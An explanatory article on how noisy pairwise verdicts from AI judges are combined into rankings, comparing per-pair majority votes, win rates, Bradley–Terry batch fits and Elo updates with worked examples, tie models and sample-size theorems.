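# Combining noisy pairwise judgements from AI judges: Elo-type ratings, win counts and majority votes

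## Pairwise judgements, AI judges and the ways of combining them

A pairwise judgement is a choice of the better of two things. People have long ranked wines and chess players from such judgements, and developers of artificial intelligence now often use a language model as the judge. The model reads two items, such as two replies to the same request, and picks the better one. It often errs, so developers collect many judgements and combine them into one ranking, mainly with majority votes, win counts, and ratings like those used in chess. These methods can produce different rankings from the same judgements, and which one works best depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes and on which pairs it has compared.

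The mathematics of pairwise comparison is much older than AI judges. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a law of comparative judgement, which uses people's choices between pairs of items to place the items on a common scale. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo described a model for rating players in incomplete chess tournaments, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented an equivalent model. In this Bradley–Terry model, each item has one strength, and the difference between two items' strengths determines the probability that one beats the other. Arpad Elo devised a rating system on similar principles, whose ratings players could work out with a pocket calculator. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. Language model developers began using these methods when people still did most of the judging. *Constitutional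 AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) measured its models' helpfulness and harmlessness in Elo points computed from crowdworkers' choices. For training, it used a language model instead of crowdworkers to judge harmlessness.

### Why developers ask a model, and why in pairs

A program can check the answers to many mathematics problems, but a summary, a piece of advice or a research plan usually has no answer key, so somebody has to judge it. Human comparison is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, as Xu, Tan and colleagues note in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labelling by a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labelling by people. Bai and colleagues also turned to AI judges because they wanted methods of supervision that could keep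 up with AI systems, which already matched or exceeded people at some tasks.

A developer could also ask the judge to grade each item separately, but that requires a fixed standard, which judges may not share. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from work on image labelling. One photograph shows a person who is clearly smiling, another shows a person who is clearly not, and a third falls in between. It is hard to say whether the third person is smiling, but easy to say which of any two people is smiling more.

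Grades also bunch together. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge's scores took only about 20 distinct values. Two responses tied 67% of the time, and in 99% of cases the top-scoring response shared its score with at least one other. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly. It nearly always named a winner, though the prompt allowed a tie, and its choices recovered differences that were lost in the scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026) likewise describes pairwise judgements as more stable and closer to human opinion than absolute scores.

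Pairwise comparison does not always beat separate scoring. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested both on academic papers, and the advantage of comparison disappeared after recalibration. This suggests that the separate scores had ranked the papers about as well and were only too high or too low overall.

### Three uses of the judgements

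In training on AI feedback, an AI judge's choices replace human preferences. Bai and colleagues generated two responses to each of many harmful requests and asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which response better satisfied a written principle. The answers helped to train a preference model, which scores individual responses, and the assistant then learned by trial and error to produce responses with high scores. Lee and colleagues trained one model on AI preferences and another on human preferences, then had people rank the outputs. For summaries, people preferred the AI-trained model to a baseline trained without either kind of feedback 71% of the time, and preferred the human-trained model to that baseline 73% of the time. When the two trained models were compared directly, people preferred each equally often.

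Developers can also turn the judgements directly into rewards. The model in training writes several answers to one request, a judge compares them, and each answer's reward depends on how it does in those comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on an NVIDIA language model, uses comparisons of all pairs of answers to each prompt, so eight answers would make 28 pairs. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), an answer's reward for each criterion is the share of the other answers it beats. Some judges also score the answers. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) first reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and places the pair on a six-point scale from "the first is far superior" to "the second is far superior". In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call pairwise comparison the de facto standard in training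 on AI feedback.

Another use is to pick the best of many outputs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that writes research hypotheses and runs a tournament among them. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time, using a simulated debate of several turns for the leading ones, and the results determine their Elo ratings. Each new hypothesis starts with 1200 points. Newer and higher-rated hypotheses get more matches, the system derives further hypotheses from the leaders, and a scientist reviews the top of the list at the end. Across 203 research goals, the best ratings rose as the system ran longer. Those ratings come from the system's own judge, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses did better in that judge's comparisons. On 11 problems, however, experts who did not know which system had written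 each hypothesis rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty and impact.

Testers also use AI judges to rank the models themselves. Artificial Analysis does this on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of 220 professional tasks, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One judge from a panel of three compares two models' finished files for the same task and decides which submission is better. The company spreads early matches evenly over tasks, judges and opponents, then favours matches between models with similar ratings because close contests are more informative. It then estimates the strengths of all the models from the whole record of matches. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings of this sort agree strongly with rankings by accuracy where correct answers exist, despite the objection that they reward style.

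### Random error and shared error

Suppose a judge compares two summaries five times, picking the slightly better one three times and the worse one twice. The two wrong answers are random errors, which vary from one repeat to the next. If the judge is right more often than not, enough repeats will put the better summary ahead. Now suppose the judge always prefers the longer summary, and the longer one is worse. Repeating the comparison will produce the same mistake every time. This is a shared error, and it can also recur across judges. Developers sometimes pool the judgements of several different models, known together as a jury, but pooling won't correct this error if all the models prefer longer answers.

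Random errors can produce preference cycles, in which the judge puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so that no ranking agrees with all three judgements. Liu and colleagues treat cycles mainly as a sign of random error, because they assume the judge measures a single quality. But a judge that attends to accuracy in one pair and style in the next could produce a cycle without any randomness. The absence of cycles also proves little, because a judge that always picks the longer answer gives a consistent ranking by length.

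Some recurring errors can be corrected. Lee and colleagues found that the order in which a judge sees two responses can sway its choice, especially with smaller models. Repeating the question in the same order would repeat the error, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This works because the developer controls the order. Errors caused by differences in length can't be corrected this way, because nobody can swap the lengths of two answers without changing anything else.

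Where no such remedy exists, extra data can do harm by making a wrong ranking look certain. Xu and colleagues show this for a related fault, pooling judges of unequal reliability as though they were equally good. As comparisons accumulate, the margin of error shrinks around a value that is still wrong, and the ranking becomes "more confidently wrong". The harm is greater when the judgements are used in training, because the model learns whatever the judge rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists bias and overconfidence in the AI judge among the things that can distort what the model is trained to optimise.

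### Majority votes, win counts and ratings

The term "majority voting" covers two procedures. In a per-pair majority vote, a developer asks about the same pair several times, or asks several judges, and keeps the more frequent answer. This reduces random error in that comparison. But as Liu and colleagues point out, it treats each comparison in isolation, so evidence that A beats B and B beats C is not used to compare A with C. Another method must still turn the resulting judgements into a ranking.

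In a label vote, several judges label a single item without comparing it to others, for example as toxic or not, and the majority decides. Narimanzadeh and colleagues call this "the majority-vote method". In their simulations of human raters, comparisons scored with Elo ratings did better than label votes under most conditions in which raters' views differed. This is partly because two people with different thresholds for "toxic" will disagree about the label of a borderline comment even if they agree on which of two comments is worse. The result supports comparing items over labelling them, but it does not show whether Elo ratings are better than other ways of combining the same comparisons.

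The most direct alternative to a rating is the win count, which ranks items by the number of comparisons each has won, or by win rate, the share of its comparisons that each has won. Win counts and ratings use the same judgements, and a majority vote on each pair can come before either. A claim that Elo beats majority voting might therefore mean that comparisons work better than labels, or that judging new pairs is more useful than judging the same pairs again, but neither finding would show that ratings beat win counts.

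Artificial Analysis uses a label vote on MLCR-AA, a science benchmark, where three judges assess each answer on its own and the majority decides. On GDPval-AA, it uses a single judge for each match, and random errors average out over the many matches each model plays.

Unlike a win count, a rating accounts for the strength of opponents. Suppose answer A has won three of its four comparisons, all against weak answers, while answer B has won two of four against the strongest answers in the pool. A win count ranks A first. A rating gives B more credit for each win than it gives A, and may rank B first, provided that enough other comparisons connect the two groups of opponents to show which is stronger. This adjustment matters most when items face different opponents. Under a balanced schedule, in which every pair meets equally often or pairs are chosen uniformly at random, no item has systematically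 easier opponents. With adaptive pairing, however, the ratings so far determine the next comparisons, so strong items meet mostly strong opponents and a win count can mislead. A difference between ratings and win counts may therefore come from how the pairs were chosen as much as from how the scores were calculated.

A rating can also carry over from one round of comparisons to the next. When a new hypothesis enters Co-Scientist's tournament, the established ones already have ratings from their earlier matches, and a win over a highly rated opponent is stronger evidence of the new hypothesis's quality than a win over a low-rated one. Win counts are harder to reuse because they depend on the opponents faced, which change between rounds.

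In the strict sense, "Elo" refers to Elo's own method, which predicts each result from the current ratings, then moves points from loser to winner, with more points moving after an upset than after an expected win. The term is also used loosely for ratings from a batch fit, which estimates all the Bradley–Terry strengths at once from the complete record. For example, Artificial Analysis computes its GDPval-AA ratings by batch fit and publishes them as Elo scores.

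### What a reliable ranking can mean

A method that is good at finding the best output may still rank the others badly. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of models that score research reports, measures separately whether a model gives the best report the highest score and whether it puts all the reports in the right order. Getting the full order right is far harder. With four reports, random guessing finds the best one time in four and the full order one time in 24. A developer who wants only the best of many outputs can ignore errors at the bottom of the list, and adaptive pairing suits that purpose because it spends most comparisons near the top. Someone who publishes a table of models needs the middle and the bottom to be right as well.

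Pairwise judgements can also be used to estimate the distances between items. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) estimates how hard examination questions are, where it matters whether one question is slightly or much harder than another. Comparing every pair among hundreds of questions would be too expensive, so it proposes a Bradley–Terry fit to place the questions on a common difficulty scale using a limited set of comparisons. Distances also matter on leaderboards. Artificial Analysis converts the Elo score from its AA-Briefcase benchmark into part of an overall index, and within the range the conversion covers, 100 Elo points correspond to 0.75 percentage points of the index. An error in the size of a gap can therefore change a model's overall standing even when the order on that benchmark is correct.

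Each of these targets also assumes a standard for what "better" means. Remeli and Hardt use accuracy on questions with known answers. Narimanzadeh and colleagues, who study matters of opinion such as toxicity, take the average view of the population as the truth. Xu and colleagues check their rankings against human preferences. A judge that favours long answers might do well when checked against human preferences, if people also favour long answers, but badly when checked for accuracy.

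## How votes, win counts and ratings are computed

Suppose a judge makes 30 judgements about four answers called S (strong), A, B and W (weak). The judge compares S with A 12 times, A with B six times and B with W 12 times, and never sees the other three pairs.

| Pair | Judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S and A | 12 | S wins 8, A wins 4 |
| A and B | 6 | A wins 4, B wins 2 |
| B and W | 12 | B wins 8, W wins 4 |

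In every pair, the winner gets two thirds of the judgements. The methods still give different results for this record because A was compared mostly with the strong answer and B mostly with the weak one.

### Per-pair majority votes

In the example, the majorities put S above A, A above B and B above W. An even number of judgements can split equally, so the developer needs a rule for that case, such as asking once more or recording a tie.

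These three verdicts give a ranking only if the developer assumes transitivity: if S is better than A, and A is better than B, then S is better than B. The order is then S, A, B, W. The judge never compared S with B, S with W or A with W, so the assumption is untested. If the developer had the judge make those comparisons and W beat S, the verdicts would form a preference cycle, and the developer would need another rule to rank the answers. A common rule ranks them by the number of pairs each wins. Applied to the three existing verdicts, it ties A and B, which each won one pair and lost one, even though A beat B.

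The majorities also don't show how far apart the items are or how firm each verdict is. The ranking counts A's win over B and S's win over A equally, but a judge choosing at random would give A at least four of the six judgements against B about one time in three, and S at least eight of the 12 against A about one time in five.

### Win counts and win rates

The simplest win count adds up each answer's wins over all its comparisons. B comes first with 10, S and A have 8 each, and W has 4. B leads S partly because B had 18 comparisons and S had only 12. Dividing each answer's wins by its number of comparisons removes that advantage and gives win rates of 67% for S, 56% for B, 44% for A and 33% for W.

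B still ranks above A, although A won their direct comparisons by four to two. In their 12 other comparisons each, A faced S and won four, while B faced W and won eight. The win rate does not adjust for the difference in opponents.

### The Bradley–Terry batch fit

In the Bradley–Terry model, if item i has the positive strength πᵢ and item j has the positive strength πⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

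An item of strength 2 therefore beats an item of strength 1 two thirds of the time. Doubling every strength changes none of these probabilities, so only the ratios matter. The developer has to fix the scale, for instance by setting W's strength to 1. Many papers use the logarithm of the strength instead, which turns the ratios into differences.

A batch fit looks for the strengths that make the whole record most probable. The probability of the record, given a set of strengths, is the likelihood. Using each answer's letter for its strength, the likelihood of the 30 judgements is

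L = (S/(S+A))^8 × (A/(S+A))^4 × (A/(A+B))^4 × (B/(A+B))^2 × (B/(B+W))^8 × (W/(B+W))^4

The strengths that maximise L meet a simple condition, which Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, set out: each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. The expected number is the sum of the item's winning probabilities over all its comparisons. If i met j nᵢⱼ times and won wᵢ comparisons in all, then for every item

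Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) = wᵢ

Strengths in the ratio 8:4:2:1 for S, A, B and W satisfy this. A is expected to win 12 × 4/12 = 4 of its comparisons with S and 6 × 4/6 = 4 of those with B, for a total of eight, which matches its actual wins. B's expected total is 6 × 2/6 + 12 × 2/3 = 10, which also matches. S is expected to win eight and W four. The batch fit therefore ranks A above B.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports an intuitive defence of the condition: it would be strange to claim, from the results alone, that a team should have won more games than it did. The paper answers that a small sample can mislead. Thirty judgements are a small sample, and the record here is only about five and a half times as probable under strengths of 8:4:2:1 as it is if all four answers are equally good.

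A computer can find the strengths by repetition. Butler and Whelan describe a method due to L. R. Ford, which starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

new πᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ (nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

If all four strengths start at 1, the first pass gives 1.33 for S, 1.11 for B, 0.89 for A and 0.67 for W, which are exactly twice the win rates. The second pass starts to correct for the strength of the opponents, and B's lead over A shrinks to 1.03 against 0.95. On the third pass A overtakes B, by 1.00 to 0.96, and further passes bring the strengths of S, A, B and W to the ratio 8:4:2:1. Butler and Whelan call the method slow but reliable.

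To publish strengths as Elo points, a developer multiplies their base-10 logarithms by 400 and adds a constant. Doubling a strength therefore adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. With the average set at 1500, S has 1681 points, A 1560, B 1440 and W 1319.

The fit also predicts comparisons the judge never made. It gives S an 80% chance of beating B, A an 80% chance of beating W, and S an 89% chance of beating W. These figures come from multiplying odds. If S is a 2-to-1 favourite over A, and A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, then S must be a 4-to-1 favourite over B. This assumption is stronger than the transitivity behind the majority votes, which implies only that S is better than B, not by how much.

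The 30 judgements can't test this assumption. They form a chain from S to W, so the model can match the result of each pair exactly. If the judge also compared S with W and W won half the time, no set of strengths would match all four results exactly. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing incompatible preferences into such a model may produce unstable or distorted rankings.

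A batch fit uses only each item's total wins from the results, as Hamilton and colleagues explain. Its only other input is how often each pair met. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results still leaves each item with one win, so the fitted strengths stay the same. Win rates start from the same totals, and the batch fit differs only by taking account of who met whom.

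Hamilton and colleagues describe that correction as a change in the number of comparisons. They divide an item's wins by its "effective matches", which decrease when its opponents were stronger than average and increase when they were weaker. A's 18 comparisons, most of them against S, count as 13.3, so its eight wins give an adjusted win rate of 60%. B's 18 comparisons count as 25, so its ten wins give 40%.

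### The same answers on a balanced schedule

Suppose the judge instead divides its 30 judgements evenly, with five on each of the six pairs. Each answer then has 15 comparisons. If the true strengths are 8:4:2:1, A should win about nine of its comparisons and B about six. The last column of the table gives the expected win rates, next to those from the original schedule.

| Answer | Win rate, original schedule | Fitted strength | Elo points | Expected win rate, balanced schedule |
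|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 67% (8 of 12) | 8 | 1681 | 79% |
| A | 44% (8 of 18) | 4 | 1560 | 60% |
| B | 56% (10 of 18) | 2 | 1440 | 40% |
| W | 33% (4 of 12) | 1 | 1319 | 21% |

The win rates now give the same order as the batch fit, because on a balanced schedule the Bradley–Terry order always matches the order by wins. The fit adds only the distances between the ratings. Chance could still put B ahead of A in any one set of 30 judgements, but it would do so under both methods.

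Butler and Whelan use this link to convert fitted strengths into round-robin winning percentages, which are easier to read. An item's percentage is the share of comparisons it would be expected to win if it met every other item equally often. A's chances against S, B and W are 33%, 67% and 80%, which average to 60%. A developer can therefore publish win rates that adjust for the opponents each item faced, without mentioning strengths or Elo points.

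Ranking methods also agree closely on real data when every item is compared with every other. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, had 20 models attempt four sets of 30 mathematics problems 80 times each, and compared 72 ways of ranking the models. They counted a model as beating another when it solved a problem the other failed. Depending on the problem set, 19 to 34 of the other methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy. These comparisons came from checked answers, so they do not show how well any method copes with a judge's errors.

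### When the fit has no finite answer

Suppose S had beaten A 12 times out of 12. For S's expected wins to equal its observed wins, the model would have to give S a 100% chance against A, and no finite strength does that. The likelihood keeps rising as S's strength grows, so Ford's method would raise that strength on every pass and never converge. Similarly, it would keep lowering the strength of an item that never wins.

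An item's strength can also be unbounded when it has both won and lost. In an example from Butler and Whelan, teams a and b beat each other once, as do c and d, and a then beats c in the only game between the two groups. Every team has won and lost, yet the best fit makes a and b infinitely stronger than c and d. To rule this out, the record must pass a test that Ford published in 1957: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. The 30 judgements pass because, in every pair compared, each item beat the other at least twice.

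If no comparisons link the two groups, the data don't support any estimate of the gap between them, even an infinite one. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that no amount of data within the groups can fix this. If a developer asks a judge to compare summaries only with other summaries of the same article, they will get a ranking for each article but no common scale across articles.

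Developers usually keep strengths finite by adding a penalty for extreme values, which is called regularisation. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), which rates 55 language models from the verdicts of AI judges, subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared log strengths from the log-likelihood. If the only data were S beating A 12 times out of 12, that penalty would put S about 940 Elo points ahead, and a penalty ten times as large would put it about 610 points ahead. The order is the same either way, but the size of the gap depends more on the developer's choice of penalty than on the judgements.

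Adding more quantities to the model makes the problem more common. To allow for a judge's preference for the answer it reads first, or for a sports team's advantage at home, Butler and Whelan use one extra number, γ:

P(i beats j when i comes first) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

A γ of 1.5 means that the first of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. Butler and Whelan added such a term to the model of the five games above, in which the home team had won every game between a and b and between c and d. The model could then explain all five results with certainty, but five games are too few to show whether the advantage is that large. With few judgements, asking in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, is safer than estimating the effect.

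### The Elo update

Before each comparison, an Elo system uses the current ratings R_A and R_B to calculate A's expected score, which is its predicted chance of winning:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability on a 400-point scale. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. After the comparison, A's rating changes by

K × (result − E_A)

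where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is the K-factor. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K at 32, a win between equals moves 16 points. A favourite with a 76% chance gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

*Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) gives the algebra behind Elo's update formula. For a single judgement, the slope of the log likelihood with respect to A's log strength is the result minus the predicted probability, which Elo's formula multiplies by K. Each update therefore moves the ratings in the direction that makes the latest judgement more likely, and K scales the step. The batch fit finds the ratings at which the steps for the whole record cancel out. At the fitted ratings, with K at 32, A's four wins over S would add 85.3 points to its rating and its eight losses to S would subtract 85.3.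 Its gains and losses against B also cancel out.

Each Elo update starts from the ratings left by the previous one, so the order of the judgements affects the final ratings. Suppose every answer starts at 1500 and K is 32. If A first beats B, it rises to 1516. Its expected score against S, still at 1500, is then 0.523, so losing to S takes away 16.7 points and leaves A at 1499.3. If A instead loses to S first, it falls to 1484. Its expected score against B is then 0.477, so beating B adds 16.7 points and leaves A at 1500.7. A batch fit or a win count would give A the same result in both cases, because neither uses the order of the judgements.

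The difference of 1.4 points is tiny, but longer runs of results produce larger differences. With A and B again starting at 1500 each, A finishes their six comparisons 31 points ahead if its four wins come first, and 70 points ahead if B's two wins come first. The batch fit to the same six results gives a gap of 120 points. Both Elo gaps are much smaller because six updates are too few to move the ratings that far from an equal start.

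A smaller K-factor reduces the effect of order. With K at 16, A's two possible ratings after one win and one loss are 1499.8 and 1500.2, about a quarter as far apart as before. But smaller steps also leave the ratings nearer their starting values after a short run. Some dependence on order is useful for chess players, because they improve and decline, and recent games are better evidence of their present strength. The quality of a finished answer doesn't change, so there is no reason to give the last judgement more weight than the first. The batch fit is therefore the better choice for a fixed set of answers when the full record is available.

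Elo can predict results better than more flexible systems even when the model behind it is wrong. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results, including people's votes between language models, and rejected it on all eight. Yet on six of them, including chess, Go and tennis, Elo or a close relative predicted the next result better than flexible systems that can represent preference cycles. On the votes between language models, all the systems did about equally well. The researchers attribute Elo's success partly to the small number of games per player, since flexible systems have more to learn and so need more data. Their finding mainly concerns prediction, and a system can predict quite well while putting two close items in the wrong order.

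### Ties

The formulas so far allow only a win or a loss, but a judge may call two answers equal or change its verdict when their order is swapped. Kargi and Salinas record a tie in the second case. A tie usually counts as half a win for each item. An item's win rate is then its wins plus half its ties, divided by its comparisons, and the Elo formula uses 0.5 as the result. If items rated 1600 and 1400 tie and K is 32, about 8 points move from the higher to the lower, because the higher-rated item did worse than its expected score of 0.76. Butler and Whelan note that half-wins break the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, which has no ties, but can work well when the aim is only to estimate strengths.

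Other models give ties a probability of their own. In Davidson's model of 1970, which Butler and Whelan also describe, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie stand in the ratio

πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ)

A larger ν means more ties, and setting ν to zero reduces the model to Bradley–Terry. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares this tie model with an earlier one by Rao and Kupper, in which the judge declares a tie whenever the difference it perceives falls below a threshold. In both models, ties are most likely between items of equal strength.

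That assumption may fail for language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines about 160,000 comparisons of AI systems by human users, 30% to 40% of which ended in a draw. Systems with close ratings were hardly more likely to draw than systems with distant ones. Draws were more common on very easy requests, where any system would do well, so a draw on such a request is weak evidence about which system is better. When the researchers left ratings unchanged after a draw, Elo's predictions of later results, including draws, became about 3% more accurate in relative terms. A tie may mean something different when it is recorded because the judge chose the same position after the answers were swapped. In that case, the judge's preference for a position outweighed any difference it saw between the answers.

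Leaving out ties can unbalance a balanced schedule, which affects win counts and batch fits. Pairs that tie often keep fewer results than pairs that seldom tie. Hariri and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry fit to the wins alone may not rank models in the same order as average accuracy, however many attempts each model makes. Half-wins avoid this problem because every comparison still counts.

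### The margins that a majority vote discards

A per-pair majority vote records one win whether a judge prefers an answer by three votes to two or by five to none. Discarding these margins can change the ranking even when the schedule is balanced. Suppose a judge compares each pair of three answers five times. X beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 3 to 2, while Y beats Z by 5 to 0. Majority voting ranks X first, with two pairs won, but the win count ranks Y first, with seven wins out of ten to X's six. A batch fit gives the same order as the win count because the schedule is balanced. If the errors are random, Y has the better claim to first place, since X's two narrow wins could easily have gone the other way.

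Taking majorities before a batch fit causes a worse problem. In the example of 30 judgements, it would reduce the record to S beating A once, A beating B once and B beating W once. No answer would then have beaten one above it, so the fit would make every rating gap infinite. Fitting the full record avoids this because it includes the ten judgements that went against the majority.

Kargi and Salinas measured how much discarding the margins distorts ratings from real AI judges. Eight judges each compared the same 18,158 pairs of responses, and the researchers checked the resulting Elo ratings of 55 models against ratings from human votes. When they kept only the most frequent verdict on each pair, the ratings were off by 56 points on average. When they used the share of judges on each side, the error fell to 44. It fell to 16 when they turned each judge's score difference into a probability,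 using human votes on other models to set how much confidence to place in a given difference. Losing the margins distorted the distances between models but hardly changed their order, whose correlation with the human order was 0.958 with either kind of vote and 0.963 with the probabilities.

Much of that gain may come from treating each win as less certain. With single judges, Kargi and Salinas also tried counting every win as 0.75 of a win, regardless of the score difference, and the average error was about the same as with individual probabilities. But they found the 0.75 using the human ratings, which a developer rating a new model wouldn't have.

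A single verdict can hide how close the decision was. A language model produces its verdict from a set of probabilities, and a judge that gives the first answer a 55% chance usually reports the same verdict as one that gives it 95%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the most likely verdict with averaging over all possible verdicts, weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

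Judges who share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can also vote 5 to 0. A method that keeps the vote margins will then place the longer answer further ahead than a majority vote would.

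## What has been proved about win counts and ratings

Proofs about ranking methods start from P(i, j), the probability that the judge prefers item i to item j when asked once. Random errors keep this probability below 1, and asking repeatedly gives a more exact estimate of it. A shared error, such as a preference for longer summaries, changes the probability itself, so no method of combining judgements can be proved to separate it from a real difference in quality. The proofs can only establish how well a method recovers the order implied by the judge's probabilities.

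Most of these results also assume that the judgements are independent. A language model that gives the same answer every time breaks this assumption, because asking it about the same pair again adds no information.

### Stochastic transitivity

With a noisy judge, "A is better than B" can only describe a tendency. Under weak stochastic transitivity, the items have an order in which the higher of any two wins at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity asks for more. If i is above j in the order, i must do at least as well as j against every opponent k:

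P(i, k) ≥ P(j, k) for every k

The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong form. In that model, i beats k with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πₖ), which rises as πᵢ rises, so a stronger item does better against every opponent. The strong form implies the weak one, because taking j as the opponent gives P(i, j) ≥ P(j, j) = 1/2.

Neither implication works in reverse. A judge that gets every pair right 60% of the time satisfies the strong form but not the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time each (odds of 3 to 2), the model requires A to beat C at odds of 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. A judge can also satisfy the weak form but not the strong form. Suppose it prefers A to B and A to C 51% of the time each, but prefers B to C 99% of the time. The better item wins every pair more often than not, but A beats C far less often than B does.

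Majority votes and win counts give different orders for the last judge. With enough repeats, per-pair majorities give the order A, B, C. But on a balanced schedule A wins 51% of its comparisons and B wins 74%, so a win count puts B first, as does a batch fit. More data will not change either result. Per-pair majorities need only weak transitivity to find the judge's order, while strong transitivity is enough for win counts to find it too.

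### What a win count recovers

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a result about win counts that does not need transitivity. They give each of n items a score

τᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ P(i, j)

which is the chance that i beats an item drawn at random from the whole set, counting a half for a draw of i itself. Under strong transitivity, and so under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores give the same order as the model. For a judge that follows no such pattern, the scores still define an order, and the theorem concerns how well win counts recover it.

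The schedule in the theorem is random but balanced. Each pair has r opportunities for a comparison, and the judge makes each comparison with probability p. If p is 1, every pair gets exactly r judgements. The task is to pick the k best items, which is harder when the last item that belongs in the group scores only slightly more than the first that does not. The difference between those two scores is the gap:

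Δₖ = τ₍ₖ₎ − τ₍ₖ₊₁₎

Shah and Wainwright prove that the k items with the most wins are the right ones, except with probability at most 1/n¹⁴, whenever

Δₖ ≥ 8 √(log n / (npr))

where log is the natural logarithm. They also prove a limit on every other method. If the gap is only a seventh of the same square root, then for any method there is some set of probabilities on which it picks the wrong group at least one time in seven. This limit assumes at least seven items and enough comparisons that few items go without any. It applies even if the probabilities come from an exact Bradley–Terry model. On a balanced schedule, then, even a rating whose model is correct can reduce the number of judgements needed in the hardest cases only by a constant factor.

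The proof compares an item a from the true top group with an item b outside it. The difference between their win totals is a sum of independent judgements. On average it is at least nprΔₖ in a's favour, while its random variation grows only like √(npr), so the average lead outgrows the variation as judgements accumulate. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, shows that b's total matches or exceeds a's with probability at most 1/n¹⁶. There are fewer than n² such pairs, so the probability that this happens for at least one pair is at most 1/n¹⁴.

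The argument treats each pair separately, so the theorem needs no model of the judge. The judge can be reliable on some pairs and nearly random on others, or even produce preference cycles. But the argument depends on the schedule, because an item's expected wins reflect its score only if it is compared with every other item equally often. The 30 judgements of S, A, B and W did not satisfy that condition.

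A developer who can accept a few mistakes in a shortlist needs only a weaker guarantee. If up to h of the k chosen items may be wrong, the guarantee depends on the gap between the items ranked k − h and k + h + 1. For a shortlist of ten with at most two wrong entries, that is the gap between the eighth and thirteenth items, which is usually much wider than the gap between the tenth and eleventh.

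### How many judgements the theorem asks for

For 100 items, a gap of 0.1 and a schedule that compares every pair, solving the inequality for r gives 64 log n / (nΔ²), or about 295 repeats per pair. With 4,950 pairs, that is almost 1.5 million judgements. The lower bound is log n / (49nΔ²), or about 0.1 judgements per pair, which is some 465 in total. The first figure is more than 3,000 times the second. The theorem therefore establishes the rate, including that halving the gap quadruples the judgements needed, but it does not give a usable estimate of how many judgements to collect.

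Part of the excess comes from requiring the chance of error to be below 1/n¹⁴, which is 10⁻²⁸ for 100 items. Shah and Wainwright note that replacing the 8 with a 4 still keeps the chance of error below 1/n², or one in 10,000 here, and this reduces the requirement to 74 repeats. Applying the inequality in their proof to an easier goal, a 95% chance of finding the single best item, gives 30 repeats. Even that is cautious, because the calculation treats all 99 rivals as being as close to the best item as the gap allows. By a normal approximation, judging every pair once puts two items with scores 0.1 apart in the right order at least 92% of the time.

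The guarantee can be very loose, even with a perfect judge. If the better item always wins, neighbouring items among the 100 have scores exactly 0.01 apart. The formula then gives about 29,500 repeats per pair, although one would be enough. It uses only the gap in scores and does not account for how reliable the judge is on each pair.

The same calculation shows why a full ranking needs far more judgements than a top group. All the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps between neighbouring items in a list of 100 can't average more than about 0.01. Guaranteeing the full order therefore takes about 100 times as many judgements as guaranteeing a top group with a gap of 0.1 below it. Shah and Wainwright also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the number of judgements needed for the full order by more than a constant factor.

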